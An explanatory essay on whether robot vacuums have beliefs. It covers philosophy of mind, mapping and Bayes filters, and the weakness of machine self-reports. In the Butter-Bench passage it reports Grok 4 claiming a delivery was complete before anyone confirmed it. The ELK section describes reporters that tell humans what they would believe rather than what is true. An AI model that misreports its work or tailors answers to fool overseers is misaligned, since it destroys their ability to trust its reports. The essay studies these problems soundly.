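# How to tell whether a robot vacuum has beliefs without trusting its answers

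## The question and what counts as a belief

A robot vacuum is a small wheeled machine that cleans floors without anyone steering it. The simplest models drive until they hit something, turn, and drive on. Many others build a floor plan of the home, keep it in memory between runs, and use it to plan their routes. Such a machine may hold a record that the kitchen door is open, and one can ask whether that record is a belief in anything like the human sense.

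Suppose the vacuum finishes a run while the kitchen door is open, then returns to its dock in the hallway, where its sensors cannot reach the kitchen. Someone then shuts the door. The vacuum now either has a false belief or merely stores an outdated number, and it is not obvious what would make the difference. An observer can read its memory and watch where it drives. Asking it is less helpful, because its answers come from software built to produce reports, which may have little to do with the code that steers it.

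In an online argument about what it takes to observe something, one commenter held that a well-known piece of advice about beliefs applies equally well to a person and a Roomba (the best-known make of robot vacuum), regardless of which is conscious. The commenter excluded plants and ice, finding nothing like a belief in them and no process that would update one. This assumes that someone could look for beliefs in a Roomba and find them. It is harder to say how to look, and that depends first on what "belief" means.

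### Belief and anticipation

In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, an essay for people who want to reason better, Eliezer Yudkowsky advises readers to ask what each belief leads them to expect to see and, better still, what it leads them to expect not to see. Two people might argue over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls with nobody near, but both would expect the same playback from a recorder left beside it, so they don't disagree about what they will experience. Yudkowsky calls a belief "floating" when it is compatible with anything that could happen. One of his examples is phlogiston, the substance that alchemists held responsible for fire, which they could use to explain any fire afterwards but not to predict anything beforehand.

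He does not equate beliefs with expectations, though. Suppose someone drops a bowling ball from a tall building and wants to know when it will crash. They believe that the building is about 120 metres high and that gravity accelerates things at 9.8 metres per second per second, so they can work out that the ball will fall for √(2 × 120 / 9.8), or about five seconds. Neither belief is an expectation of a noise, but together they imply one.

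A record about a door would have to work in the same way. "The kitchen door is open" implies a sensor reading only when combined with the machine's position and a model of how its distance sensor behaves. From a certain spot in the hallway, for example, a beam through the doorway should travel four metres to the far kitchen wall. The record also rules out a return from one metre away, where the door would be if it were shut.

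A machine's *internal state* is everything it holds in memory at a given moment that can affect what it does next. *Anticipation* is what the internal state implies about the next sensor readings before they arrive. Yudkowsky wrote about experiences, and someone in the online argument reasonably asked what an experience would be for a Roomba. Sensor readings can replace experiences here because the reasoning only requires the state to rule out some inputs in advance. A *belief* is a state that can be true or false about the world, responds to evidence, sets expectations and guides action.

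Roboticists call the probability that a robot stores for some fact its "belief", so in their sense a vacuum that stores such probabilities has beliefs by definition. *Estimate* is the safer word. If a vacuum stores an estimate of 0.95 that the doorway is clear, we can still ask whether that estimate is a belief.

Under this definition, a machine with no experiences could have beliefs, and a creature doesn't count as having beliefs just because it has sensations. Some philosophers would reserve the word "belief" for conscious beings. They can substitute "belief-like state", since the tests would be the same.

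People's willingness to describe robots in mental terms doesn't help either. The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of geometric shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) recalls an electrician who explained how to protect a water pump from lightning by saying that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best. The advice was sound, but nobody would conclude from it that lightning has wants. Likewise, an owner's remark that the vacuum "thinks the door is open" is only evidence about how owners talk.

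### What a thermostat believes

Philosophers have debated much of this using a simpler household device, the thermostat. The computer scientist John McCarthy described one that turns the heat off one degree above its setting, turns it on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. The philosopher John Searle mocked this idea. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his favourite exaggerated claim about computers and says he admires McCarthy's courage.

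McCarthy granted that anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and he admitted that he pressed the example partly to provoke. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict, understand or repair the machine. He wrote B(s, p) to mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. The sentence is in the observer's language, so the thermostat doesn't need a concept of "too cold".

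He then listed what makes one choice of B better than another. The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, be fairly consistent, and change sensibly, and not too fast, as new input arrives. The machine should mostly do what those beliefs imply will achieve its goals. If two ascriptions account for the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, which is why we ascribe no beliefs to stones.

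McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to a machine could help people diagnose its faults. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. In fact, a controller had sent the right command, but a valve had stuck. Similarly, a vacuum that never cleans the kitchen may have a false record or a jammed wheel, and the two need different repairs. McCarthy wanted to say that even a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut knows whether the room is cold, because that would help whoever came to repair it.

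Dennett says we can predict an object's behaviour from its physical make-up, from what its designers built it to do, or by taking what he calls the *intentional stance*, which treats the object as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything is a believer if this method reliably predicts a lot of its behaviour, and no further fact is needed.

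That looks far too generous, and he raises the objection himself. The lectern in his lecture room behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He replies that the stance adds no predictive power in this case, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs to fit.

The thermostat has a slightly better claim to beliefs. Dennett, "going along with the gag", grants it perhaps half a dozen, but argues that they have little content, because the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other parts. He then imagines giving it an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of things its states could sensibly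 be about. He sees no sharp dividing line on the way from thermostats through household robots to people. On his view, a vacuum with a floor plan is a believer to some degree, well above the thermostat and very far below its owner.

An engineer may object that she can predict the vacuum from its program, so its "beliefs" exist only for people who know less than she does. Dennett answers by imagining Martians who can predict human beings particle by particle. They could forecast every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and still miss that indefinitely many other movements would have placed the same order. That pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it for prediction.

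*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the requirement that an explanation in terms of beliefs should unify behaviour that no single mechanical explanation unifies. This seems to rule out attributing beliefs to thermostats, just as the requirement of economy rules out attributing them to stones.

Attributing beliefs to a system is justified only if doing so groups together behaviors that a mechanic would have to explain separately. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything common to all these episodes and no others. A thermostat fails this test because the same mechanism closes its switch every time. A robot vacuum is harder to classify. It might stop cleaning the kitchen after a bump, a distance reading or an instruction in the app, which looks like the required variety. But an engineer could say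 that the same number in memory changed each time. Philosophers disagree about whether this explanation replaces the belief or identifies it.

### Detectors and maps

Some people take a belief to be an inner state, traditionally pictured as a map by which its owner steers. *Belief and Cognitive Science* (Moore, 2021) defends this view against the rival view that to believe something is to have a set of dispositions. Eric Schwitzgebel's superficialism is one version of the rival view.

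The Brains Blog's *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* lists four notions of representation distinguished by William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science. Two of them matter for a robot vacuum: the model, such as a map, and the detector, a state that a system uses because it indicates some condition. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey (2009) tests such notions with what he calls the job description challenge, which requires showing that a thing functions as a representation in the system. He thinks detectors fail. *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of Ramsey's book, reports Ramsey's conclusion that only structured representation stays true to the idea of representation, while the other uses of the term are closer to receptors or links in a causal chain.

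The temperature-sensitive part of a thermostat is a detector in this sense, because cold air changes it and the change closes a switch. The vacuum's bumper is another, since the wheels reverse when the door presses it. A floor plan, by contrast, has a layout that corresponds to the layout of the rooms, and the route planner works on it in place of the rooms. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) describes the general idea that structural representations are supposed to count as representations because they function as internal models of distant systems. When the door is shut and the vacuum is on its dock, the floor plan can be wrong about the kitchen, but the bumper can't, because it registers nothing about the kitchen.

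*Representation Re-construed* defends detectors by keeping the causal notion but applying it only to systems that people construe as organisms. That may suit biology, but it is a weak test for a vacuum because the answer depends on whether the observer chooses to see the machine as an organism. The line between detector and map is also not perfectly sharp, since a theorem in control theory holds that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

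A map that matches the home is still not enough for belief, since a paper floor plan can match it too and believes nothing. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Are Language Models Rational?* with a dictionary and animal tracks in snow, which carry information without knowing anything. They add that a belief, unlike an act of imagination, is defective simply by being false. It is unclear whether anything in a vacuum's map meets this condition. Its designers might pad every obstacle on the map by two centimetres so that the machine does not scrape the furniture. The padded strip is then a false record of where the furniture stands, but it works as the designers intended. The door entry is a better candidate for a belief, because a false value there makes the machine plan a route that it cannot drive.

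### Four conditions, from language models to vacuums

The most usable list of requirements comes from work on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next word. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions, each of which comes in degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because its behaviour provides little evidence of what it believes. It has no body, and nobody can elicit its real opinions by paying it for good forecasts. A vacuum has a body but does little besides move around and clean, and its memory can be inspected in much the same way as a language model's internals, so the conditions apply to it fairly well.

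Accuracy requires that what the observer reads out of the system be mostly true where the system ought to be right, because true beliefs are supposed to explain success. For the vacuum, that means walls and the doors it passed a minute ago. A door that someone has shut since then is not included, so one false entry does not count against the whole record. But accuracy alone proves little. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes, small separate models that other researchers had trained to detect truth and falsehood from a language model's internal state. The probes scored above 80% on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the two added negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. Similarly, if a household keeps its kitchen door open by day and shut by night, a number in the vacuum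 that seems to track whether the door is open may instead track daylight.

Coherence requires that the contents fit together and stay the same when rephrased. A vacuum has no sentences to rephrase, but it can meet the same doorway from the hallway and from the kitchen, and its two records of the doorway should agree. If the only door to the kitchen is recorded as shut, the planner should not treat the kitchen as reachable. The standard doesn't apply to a bump-and-turn machine that keeps no record, so such a machine is not incoherent, just as a toaster is not irrational (Hofweber and colleagues' example). Coherence is also easy to achieve without accuracy, since last month's floor plan may be consistent and still show every chair in the wrong place.

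Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work across subjects. A rule that decodes what the vacuum's memory records about the kitchen door should also work for the bathroom door and the sofa. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, included partly for the interpreter's benefit, and they report some weak evidence that language models don't meet it. A vacuum meets it almost automatically if its engineers chose a single format for the whole floor plan, but if the vacuum runs on a trained network, uniformity would have to be established by testing.

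Use requires that the system rely on the representation, as it would on a belief, to decide what to do. The two authors illustrate this with an imaginary model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it pick the newspaper, that is evidence of use. They concede that the test is hard to run in general, because the effect of a changed belief depends on the system's aims, and nobody has a full account of a language model's aims. The vacuum is easier to test because it has to cover the floor and return to its dock, so one can work out beforehand how a changed door entry should alter its route.

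They leave open whether beliefs must also be coherent over time, since standard language models keep no memory from one session to the next. That question has to be settled for a vacuum, because its record about the door must last through the hours on the dock and then change when the machine encounters a shut door. McCarthy's requirement that beliefs change sensibly with input, and not too fast, supplies the missing criterion.

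### What an observer has to check

The first step is to establish that part of the vacuum's internal state has content, meaning that it varies with whether the kitchen door is open and not with the daylight or the time since the last run. This state must also be able to be wrong about the door. Accuracy, coherence and uniformity are all relevant to both requirements.

The observer needs to check anticipation separately, because a record could match the door's position but have no bearing on what the machine is set to receive next. The check is whether the state implies, before the beam goes out, a long distance reading through the doorway, and whether a short reading then changes the state.

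A belief also has to guide action. A stored floor plan that exists only for display in the app might be accurate without affecting where the robot drives. The observer has to find out whether the robot would have driven elsewhere if the plan had been different and everything else the same.

Last, attributing beliefs to the vacuum must predict something that a plainer description does not. For instance, it might predict that after an evening on the dock, the vacuum will set out for the kitchen along a route that the shut door now blocks. If "turn when the bumper closes" predicts every movement just as well, attributing beliefs adds no predictive power, as with Dennett's lectern.

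## What a robot vacuum stores about a home

Before testing whether a vacuum's memory changes when the kitchen door is opened or closed, an observer needs to know whether the vacuum keeps any record of the kitchen, since some don't. Four designs differ in this respect: one bumps into things and turns, one builds a map, one steers with a trained network, and one has an added language model.

### The bump-and-turn vacuum of 2002

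The first Roomba, which went on sale in September 2002, had to clean without any record of its position. Its inventor, Joe Jones (2020), recalls in *Don't Fear the Robot* that people advised his team to make it keep track of the places it had cleaned and avoid them. A robot can't do that unless it can work out where it is, and around 2000 the necessary sensors would have added more than $1,000 to the cost.

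Jones describes the core of the Roomba's program as two behaviours. Cruise drives the robot forward without using any sensors. Escape uses two switches on the front bumper. If the left one closes, Escape spins the robot to the right, and if the right one closes, it spins the robot to the left. When both behaviours send commands at once, a short piece of code called an arbiter gives priority to Escape. The finished robot had a few more behaviours, but Jones says that people who tell him what a Roomba is thinking always imagine far more than is there.

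The patent *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, by Jones and Mass, describes a preferred version with 256 bytes of working memory, enough for about three lines of text, and 16 kilobytes of permanent storage for the program. The machine sold in shops may have differed in detail. The working memory holds, for example, the average bump distance, how long and how far the robot has run, which behaviour is in control, and the current motor commands. After a bump, the program picks a new heading partly at random, using the last digits of a timer. A map would not have fitted in working memory, because a room five metres square contains 10,000 five-centimetre squares, and storing even one bit for each would take 1,250 bytes.

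A *reactive controller*, like the one Jones built, is a program that turns current sensor readings into movements and keeps little or no record of the surroundings. Tribelhorn and Dodds, in *Evaluating the Roomba*, confirm that the built-in behaviours of the early models kept no map and no location beyond what they needed to react. The two then connected unaltered Roombas to an outside computer, which tracked their position and drew simple maps. So the same robot hardware can be reactive or use a map, depending on the program.

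### Vacuums that store more

Most mapping vacuums have a sensor that detects things beyond the bumper. It may be a lidar, a spinning laser that measures the distance to whatever its beam hits in each direction, or a camera that picks out visual features. The Roomba 980 uses a camera, according to Explain That Stuff. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, says its lidar models add newly found space to a saved map after a job and use the dock as a reference point when they set out. The vacuum in the story of the kitchen door is of this kind.

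Shops sell mapping vacuums in 2026. The *Roborock Q7 M5 Robot Vacuum Review* (August 2026) covers a budget model that maps with a lidar turret, so owners no longer have to pay luxury prices for a map. Liebergall (2025) reported in *Roomba bites the dust* that iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, when it still had 42% of the American market, and announced that its main manufacturer would take it over. Bump-and-turn machines may survive among the cheapest models.

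A trained network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted by training, rather than on rules somebody wrote. It can turn sensor readings directly into wheel commands. If it has a memory, it carries a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers from one moment to the next. The position of the kitchen door may affect many of them, but no engineer decided which. In *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that builders can trace each sensor value through a robot's wiring and code, which nobody can do with an animal, but he adds that some AI techniques make the robot's handling of those values less transparent. Using a network to steer a household vacuum still seems to be a research design. In vacuums on sale, networks tend to have narrower jobs, such as recognising a shoe or a cable in a camera picture.

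A robot vacuum may use a language model to talk to the owner, to plan the cleaning, or both. The model stores a great deal about kitchens in general from its training text, but that text did not mention this particular kitchen door. Any information it has about the door must come from the conversation so far or from the vacuum's map, if the designers gave it access to the map. A model that only talks can produce the sentence "the kitchen door is open" without affecting the wheels, but if the model also plans, the same sentence in its working text may determine which room the robot cleans next. Many vacuums take spoken commands, but a voice assistant may not contain a language model, and if it does, that model may not help steer. The label on the box therefore doesn't establish whether a vacuum on sale in 2026 has a language model or uses one to plan.

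### How a mapping vacuum builds and uses its map

A mapping vacuum needs a map to work out its position, but it also needs its position to draw the map. The usual solution is to alternate between the two, doing a little of each at a time.

The program starts by predicting the robot's position from the motion of its wheels. Sensors count each wheel's turns to measure how far it has rolled. The average of the two distances gives how far the robot has gone, and the difference between them gives how far it has turned. Roboticists call this dead reckoning. *Agents Modeling the World* explains that it fails by itself because wheels slip and are never exactly the right size, so the errors add up until the estimate is useless. Tribelhorn and Dodds measured errors of 11.5% in distance and 12.4% in angle when using the Roomba's uncorrected wheel readings. On a four-metre trip down the hallway, that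 distance error would put the robot almost half a metre out, which is more than half the width of many doorways.

Next, the program compares the sensor readings with the map. For each position where the robot might be, it calculates from the map the distances the sensor should measure. From one spot the beam should travel 1.2 metres to the left-hand wall, but from half a metre further on it should pass through the bathroom doorway. The program then raises the probability of positions that fit the actual readings and lowers the rest, which corrects the prediction. One common method keeps many candidate positions, called particles, and discards the ones that fit badly. Tribelhorn and Dodds generally used 300 particles to track a Roomba on a map they supplied, using only its bump sensors.

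After correcting the position, the program can update the map. A standard kind of map is the *occupancy grid*, a floor plan divided into cells, each with a stored probability that something blocks it. If a beam travels three metres before it hits something, the program lowers the probability for the cells along its path, which are probably clear, and raises it for the cell at the end, which is probably blocked.

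To find a route, the planner then treats cells above some probability as impassable, often adds a margin around them, and searches for a short path through the rest. *AI and the future of robot vacuum cleaners* (Touretzky, 2021) gives building a map and planning from it as an example of representation and reasoning.

If a doorway is 80 centimetres wide and the cells of a plain grid are five centimetres across, the grid stores the doorway as a row of 16 numbers. No entry is labelled "kitchen door", and "the kitchen door is open" is an observer's summary of those numbers. The arithmetic is easier if we pretend that the vacuum stores a single number for the door.

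### Updating the estimate for the door

The rule behind these corrections is the *Bayes filter*, which alternates between predicting and correcting. Let x be the state of the world (here, whether the door is open or shut), u what the robot does, and z the sensor reading. At each time t, the filter computes

predicted(xₜ) = Σ p(xₜ | uₜ, xₜ₋₁) × bel(xₜ₋₁)

bel(xₜ) = η × p(zₜ | xₜ) × predicted(xₜ)

where *bel* is the stored estimate and the sum runs over the states that the door could have been in a moment earlier. To predict, the filter multiplies the probability of each earlier state by the chance that it has led to the state in question, and adds up the results. To correct, it multiplies each prediction by the probability of getting the actual reading if that state were the true one. The factor η is whatever number makes the final probabilities add up to one.

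Robotics courses often teach the filter with a door. In *Recursive State Estimation*, a robot with a camera starts with a probability of 0.5 that the door is open. In the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, the products after the first reading are 0.3 for open and 0.1 for closed. They add up to 0.4, so η is 2.5, and multiplying each product by η gives the new estimates, 0.75 and 0.25.

The vacuum in the hallway starts out surer of itself. It has stored a probability of 0.10 that the kitchen door is shut. Its sensor gives a "blocked" reading with probability 0.9 if the door is shut and 0.2 if it is open, since a passing pet can also stop the beam. Suppose that one blocked reading arrives:

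shut: 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09

open: 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18

The two products add up to 0.27, so the new estimate that the door is shut is 0.09 / 0.27, or 0.33. The sensor detects a shut door nine times out of ten, and yet "open" is still twice as likely as "shut", because the vacuum began with strong odds the other way. A second blocked reading raises the estimate to 0.69 and a third to 0.91. (The 0.27 is also the probability that the vacuum's estimate gave to a blocked reading before it came, which is the starting point for measuring surprise.)

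Each blocked reading multiplies the odds that the door is shut by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, so three of them raise the odds from 1:9 to 1:2, then to 2.25:1, then to about 10:1. A clear reading has probability 0.1 if the door is shut and 0.8 if it is open, so it divides the odds by eight. One clear reading after the three blocked ones would lower the probability that the door is shut to 0.56. A less reliable sensor changes the estimate much less. In lecture slides from the University of Washington, a reading with probability 0.5 if the door is open and 0.6 if it isn't lowers the probability that the door is open only from 0.67 to 0.625.

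All of these sums assume that the readings are independent once we know whether the door is open. That fails if the cat is lying in the doorway. Three blocked readings then have a single cause and should count as roughly one, so the estimate should stay near 0.33, but the filter will still raise it to 0.91. A designer could add the cat to the list of possible states, or count only readings taken from different places or at well-separated times.

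While the vacuum is on its dock, it gets no readings from the kitchen, so only the prediction step can change the estimate. If the designer assumes that doors stay where they are, a 0.10 probability that the door is shut in the evening is still 0.10 in the morning. A designer might instead assume a 5% chance in each hour that someone opens a shut door or shuts an open one. The estimate then rises to 0.14 after one hour and 0.33 after eight, and gradually approaches 0.5. If someone has shut the door, both programs still rate "open" as more likely, but the one that allows for change does so with much less confidence.

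### Phantom rooms

Mirrors violate the independence assumption in a way that more readings can't correct. Suppose a mirror one metre from the vacuum reflects the beam onto a wardrobe two metres from the mirror. The program assumes that beams travel in straight lines, so it puts an obstacle three metres ahead and marks everything before it as clear, including the space behind the mirror. The next reading from the same place repeats the mistake and makes the stored probabilities more extreme.

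Owners have complained for years about phantom rooms on their vacuums' maps. In *Mirror problems*, a thread on Roborock's support forum, a staff member explained in 2022 that a mirror may reflect the robot's laser and make the robot register a room inside the mirror. One owner reported that a mirrored room overlapped a real one, and that the robot then tried to drive through a wall when moving between rooms. Another could no longer divide his rooms in the app because fake rooms had merged with the real ones on either side. In November 2025 a third was still trying to remove ghost rooms caused by a floor-length mirror and an open iron staircase. In *Ghost image of house*, Ricliz complains of having to remap the house at least once a week because the vacuum saves the phantom version over the backup.

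Glass causes a different kind of error. eufy's *Why do certain unknown areas appear on the map*, a support page from November 2025, explains that the lidar on one model sits higher than the lower frame of a sliding glass door, so it also maps what is outside. Owners can't delete these areas, though the company says they don't affect cleaning. The area outside exists, and the cells mapped as clear may well be clear. The error is treating any place the laser can reach as a place the robot can go. *The Roomba Who Knew Too Much* retells a deleted Reddit post about a Roomba that mapped a patio as a room and, in this telling, returned to the glass door on every run. The account is second-hand and embroidered, but eufy's page makes it easy to believe that the patio couldn't be deleted from the map.

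Makers usually suggest drawing a no-go zone on the map, and Dreame's *Robot Vacuum Navigation Problems* recommends frosted film on the lower part of the glass. A no-go zone can keep the robot away while leaving the phantom room on the map. An observer who saw the vacuum avoid the mirror might conclude that it had corrected its map, when it was only following its owner's instruction.

Maps built by touch can be wrong too. One owner in the Roborock thread had a Roomba i7 that ignored mirrors because it couldn't detect them. But when it got stuck, it added nonexistent extensions to rooms, presumably because its wheels kept turning. When Tribelhorn and Dodds mapped a straight hallway from uncorrected wheel readings, their program produced three walls at right angles to each other.

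A map that was right when the vacuum made it can become wrong when someone moves the furniture. iFixit advises owners to delete such a map and make a new one with all the doors open. If the kitchen door were shut, the vacuum would record a barrier across the doorway and no kitchen beyond it, and that record would become false when somebody opened the door.

### What a bump-and-turn vacuum can get wrong

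The 2002 Roomba would drive into a mirror and turn away. If a bumper switch sticks, or a curtain is too soft to press it, the resulting error is only about what is touching the robot now, and the robot doesn't record a room that isn't there. Its memory also holds nothing that would become false if someone shut the kitchen door while it was switched off.

That memory can still hold a few values that outlast the current reading and don't fit the room. Jones and Mass describe an option in which the robot follows walls for longer if it has been hitting a lot of obstacles, which they treat as a measure of clutter. If its owner carries it from a cramped study into an empty hall, the count will still reflect the study for a while. Their preferred version also has buttons for small, medium and large rooms, and the owner can press the wrong one. None of these values records where anything is. A shut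 kitchen door might make the bumps more frequent, but so would an extra chair, and the count doesn't distinguish between them.

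## Why the machine's answers are weak evidence

An owner who wants to know whether the vacuum has recorded the kitchen door as open could ask it. The reply would be a *self-report*, meaning any output by voice, app or text about the machine's own state. Strictly, "the kitchen door is open" is about the door, but an observer looking for beliefs uses it as evidence of what the vacuum has stored about the door. This works only if the record that steers the wheels helped to produce the sentence.

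### Three ways to produce the same answer

In the simplest design, the vacuum sends a numbered status code, and the app plays a phrase that an engineer wrote for that code. Suppose code 31 means that the route planner can find a way into the kitchen, and the phrase is "The kitchen door is open." The planner works from the floor plan, so the state that steers the wheels contributes to the answer, but only by selecting a phrase from a short list. The phrase is the same whether the vacuum gives the doorway a 0.6 or a 0.99 chance of being clear. It can also be out of date. If the vacuum meets a shut door while the wifi is down, and the app keeps the last code it received, the phrase describes the old floor plan. Or the engineer may have tied the phrase to something else, such as the absence of a no-go zone in the kitchen. Someone with the source code could quickly trace what triggers the phrase,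 which can't be done from the voice alone.

In a second design, a language model receives the owner's question and a short summary of the vacuum's log. If the summary includes "18:04, passed kitchen doorway, no obstacle", the model might answer "Yes, it's open." The vacuum, however, steers by its floor plan. The log line and the floor plan usually agree because both come from the same laser reading, but neither depends on the other. If someone marked the doorway as blocked on the floor plan, the vacuum would stop going to the kitchen, but the model would still answer yes. If someone edited the log instead, the answer would change but the route would not. And if the log had no line about the door, the model might still give a confident answer.

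The third design is a single network trained end to end, which means that training adjusts the whole path from sensor readings to outputs at once. It produces both wheel commands and words from one internal state. This makes a link between steering and answering possible, but someone still has to show that the link exists, even though this design's answers seem the most trustworthy. Some of the numbers in that state could affect mainly the wheels while others affect mainly the words. If training rewards clean floors and correct answers separately, the network could end up with two records of the door that agreed in every home it was trained in but could differ elsewhere.

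### A robot that could not recharge

Andon Labs built a small research robot much like the second design and gave language models control of it (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025, *Butter-Bench*). The robot had a tray and a wheeled base made by iRobot. Its own software built the map, tracked its position, avoided obstacles and planned paths. The language model received photographs, pictures of the map and status readings, and chose one action at a time, such as driving forward, going to a point on the map, docking or sending a message. The model could not directly access the numbers the software used to plan paths. In many larger robots too, a language model plans and a second model controls the joints and grippers.

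The six tasks were to find some packages, work out which one held butter, notice that a person had left their usual place, wait for someone to confirm taking the butter, plan a long route in legs of at most four metres, and make a whole delivery. Three people who operated the robot through the same tools succeeded 95% of the time on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. Llama 4 Maverick came last at 7%. No model ever noticed that the person had left. The models date from 2025, and each attempted each task five times, so a single success changes a task score by 20 points.

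In some of the runs, a result or a message was weak evidence of what the model had worked out. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on the route-planning task, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of walls, and the failed attempts let the robot drift around a corner until the kitchen was in range. In another run, Grok 4 sent a message saying that the butter had been delivered, then docked six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed taking it.

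The most widely shared output came from early development, not from a scored run. The battery was running down, the dock was malfunctioning, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the same instruction to redock. Its first replies gave the error and the battery level and suggested checking for obstacles. About twenty attempts later, it was producing mock error logs, an announcement that the system had achieved consciousness, therapy notes about "docking anxiety", and a musical to a tune from *Cats*. eWeek's *When Robots Panic* (2025) described a robot that panicked about death when told to pass the butter, but the instruction in the transcript is to redock.

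The battery level of 19%, the voltage of 14.11 and the current of −0.91 amps are status readings, which are easy to check. They appear in both the sober second reply and the therapy notes. Since the readings stayed the same, they can't explain why the replies turned from an error report into a musical. But the transcript grew with every failure, and the model processed it before writing each new reply. Language models continue text in keeping with what comes before it, and there is plenty of fiction about robots breaking down. One of the lines in the replies is the computer's refusal from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to "pass the butter" with the lines of a cartoon robot that despairs on learning that its purpose is to pass butter.

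None of this rules out an internal state that deserves to be called anxiety, because nobody reports having examined the model's activity during the run. But the text is poor evidence for one, since a model with no such state could have produced it in the same way. The text is also a poor guide to the robot's movements, because the model issued a command to dock and other software tried to carry it out. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't recreate the episode with newer models, though Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt.

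### Reporters trained on human answers

An engineer might try training the vacuum to answer correctly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why this could fail. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A trained predictor takes in the camera picture and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the picture correctly. To get this information out, the engineers add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

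People can only train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. The first, which Christiano and colleagues call the *direct translator*, converts the predictor's state into human terms. The predictor might store what is at each point in space, and the translator would check whether the diamond's position counts as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A vacuum would need a similar translation to turn a row of numbers on its floor plan into "the kitchen door is open". The second reporter, the *human simulator*, predicts what a person would conclude from the picture and the actions, so its answers differ from the direct translator's only when a person would be fooled.

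Suppose the vacuum has bumped into a closed glass door to the kitchen. Its floor plan shows the doorway as blocked, but its camera picture shows a clear view into the kitchen. If the trainers judged answers by camera pictures of wooden doors, both reporters would have learned to answer correctly about wooden doors. When asked about the glass door, the direct translator would answer "shut" and the human simulator "open", but the vacuum would avoid the doorway in both cases.

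Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would translate, since the predictor has already computed what is happening in the scene. They don't claim that training would produce the human simulator, but they worry that nothing in the training data favours the translator, and that any mistakes in the human answers favour the simulator, which would copy them. They also reject a training method if they can describe even one plausible case in which it fails. This strict standard makes sense for a powerful system whose plans nobody can follow. With a vacuum, the trainers can walk to the kitchen and check what is there, so they can include glass doors in the training data.

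Checking the door also has a drawback. If someone shuts the door while the vacuum is docked, the vacuum's record still lists it as open, but the trainers know it is shut and would reward the answer "shut". The reporter can't detect the door from the dock, but it might learn that people in this household usually shut it in the evening, and answer "shut" then even while the planner still sends the vacuum to the kitchen. As its answers became more accurate about the door, they would become less accurate about the record.

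One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could treat the state as an arbitrary number and use it to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the picture. Its answers would change with the state but wouldn't reflect what the state represents. The answers also need to change in the way that the state's content implies.

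### Reports that follow an altered state

Some self-reports have passed a test of this kind. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered the internal state of Claude models and checked whether their answers reflected the change. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The first step was to record a model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, just before it answered "Tell me about dust." Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern associated with dust. Lindsey then added that pattern to the model's activations in a different conversation, where the model had been told that someone might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one.

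At the best injection strength and the best place in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a detection only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. When Lindsey injected the patterns before unrelated questions that normally got a "no", the share of yeses did not rise, which suggests that the patterns were not simply making "yes" more likely. The detection rate was still 18% when the model could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests that it was not claiming detections just so it could talk about the injected concept.

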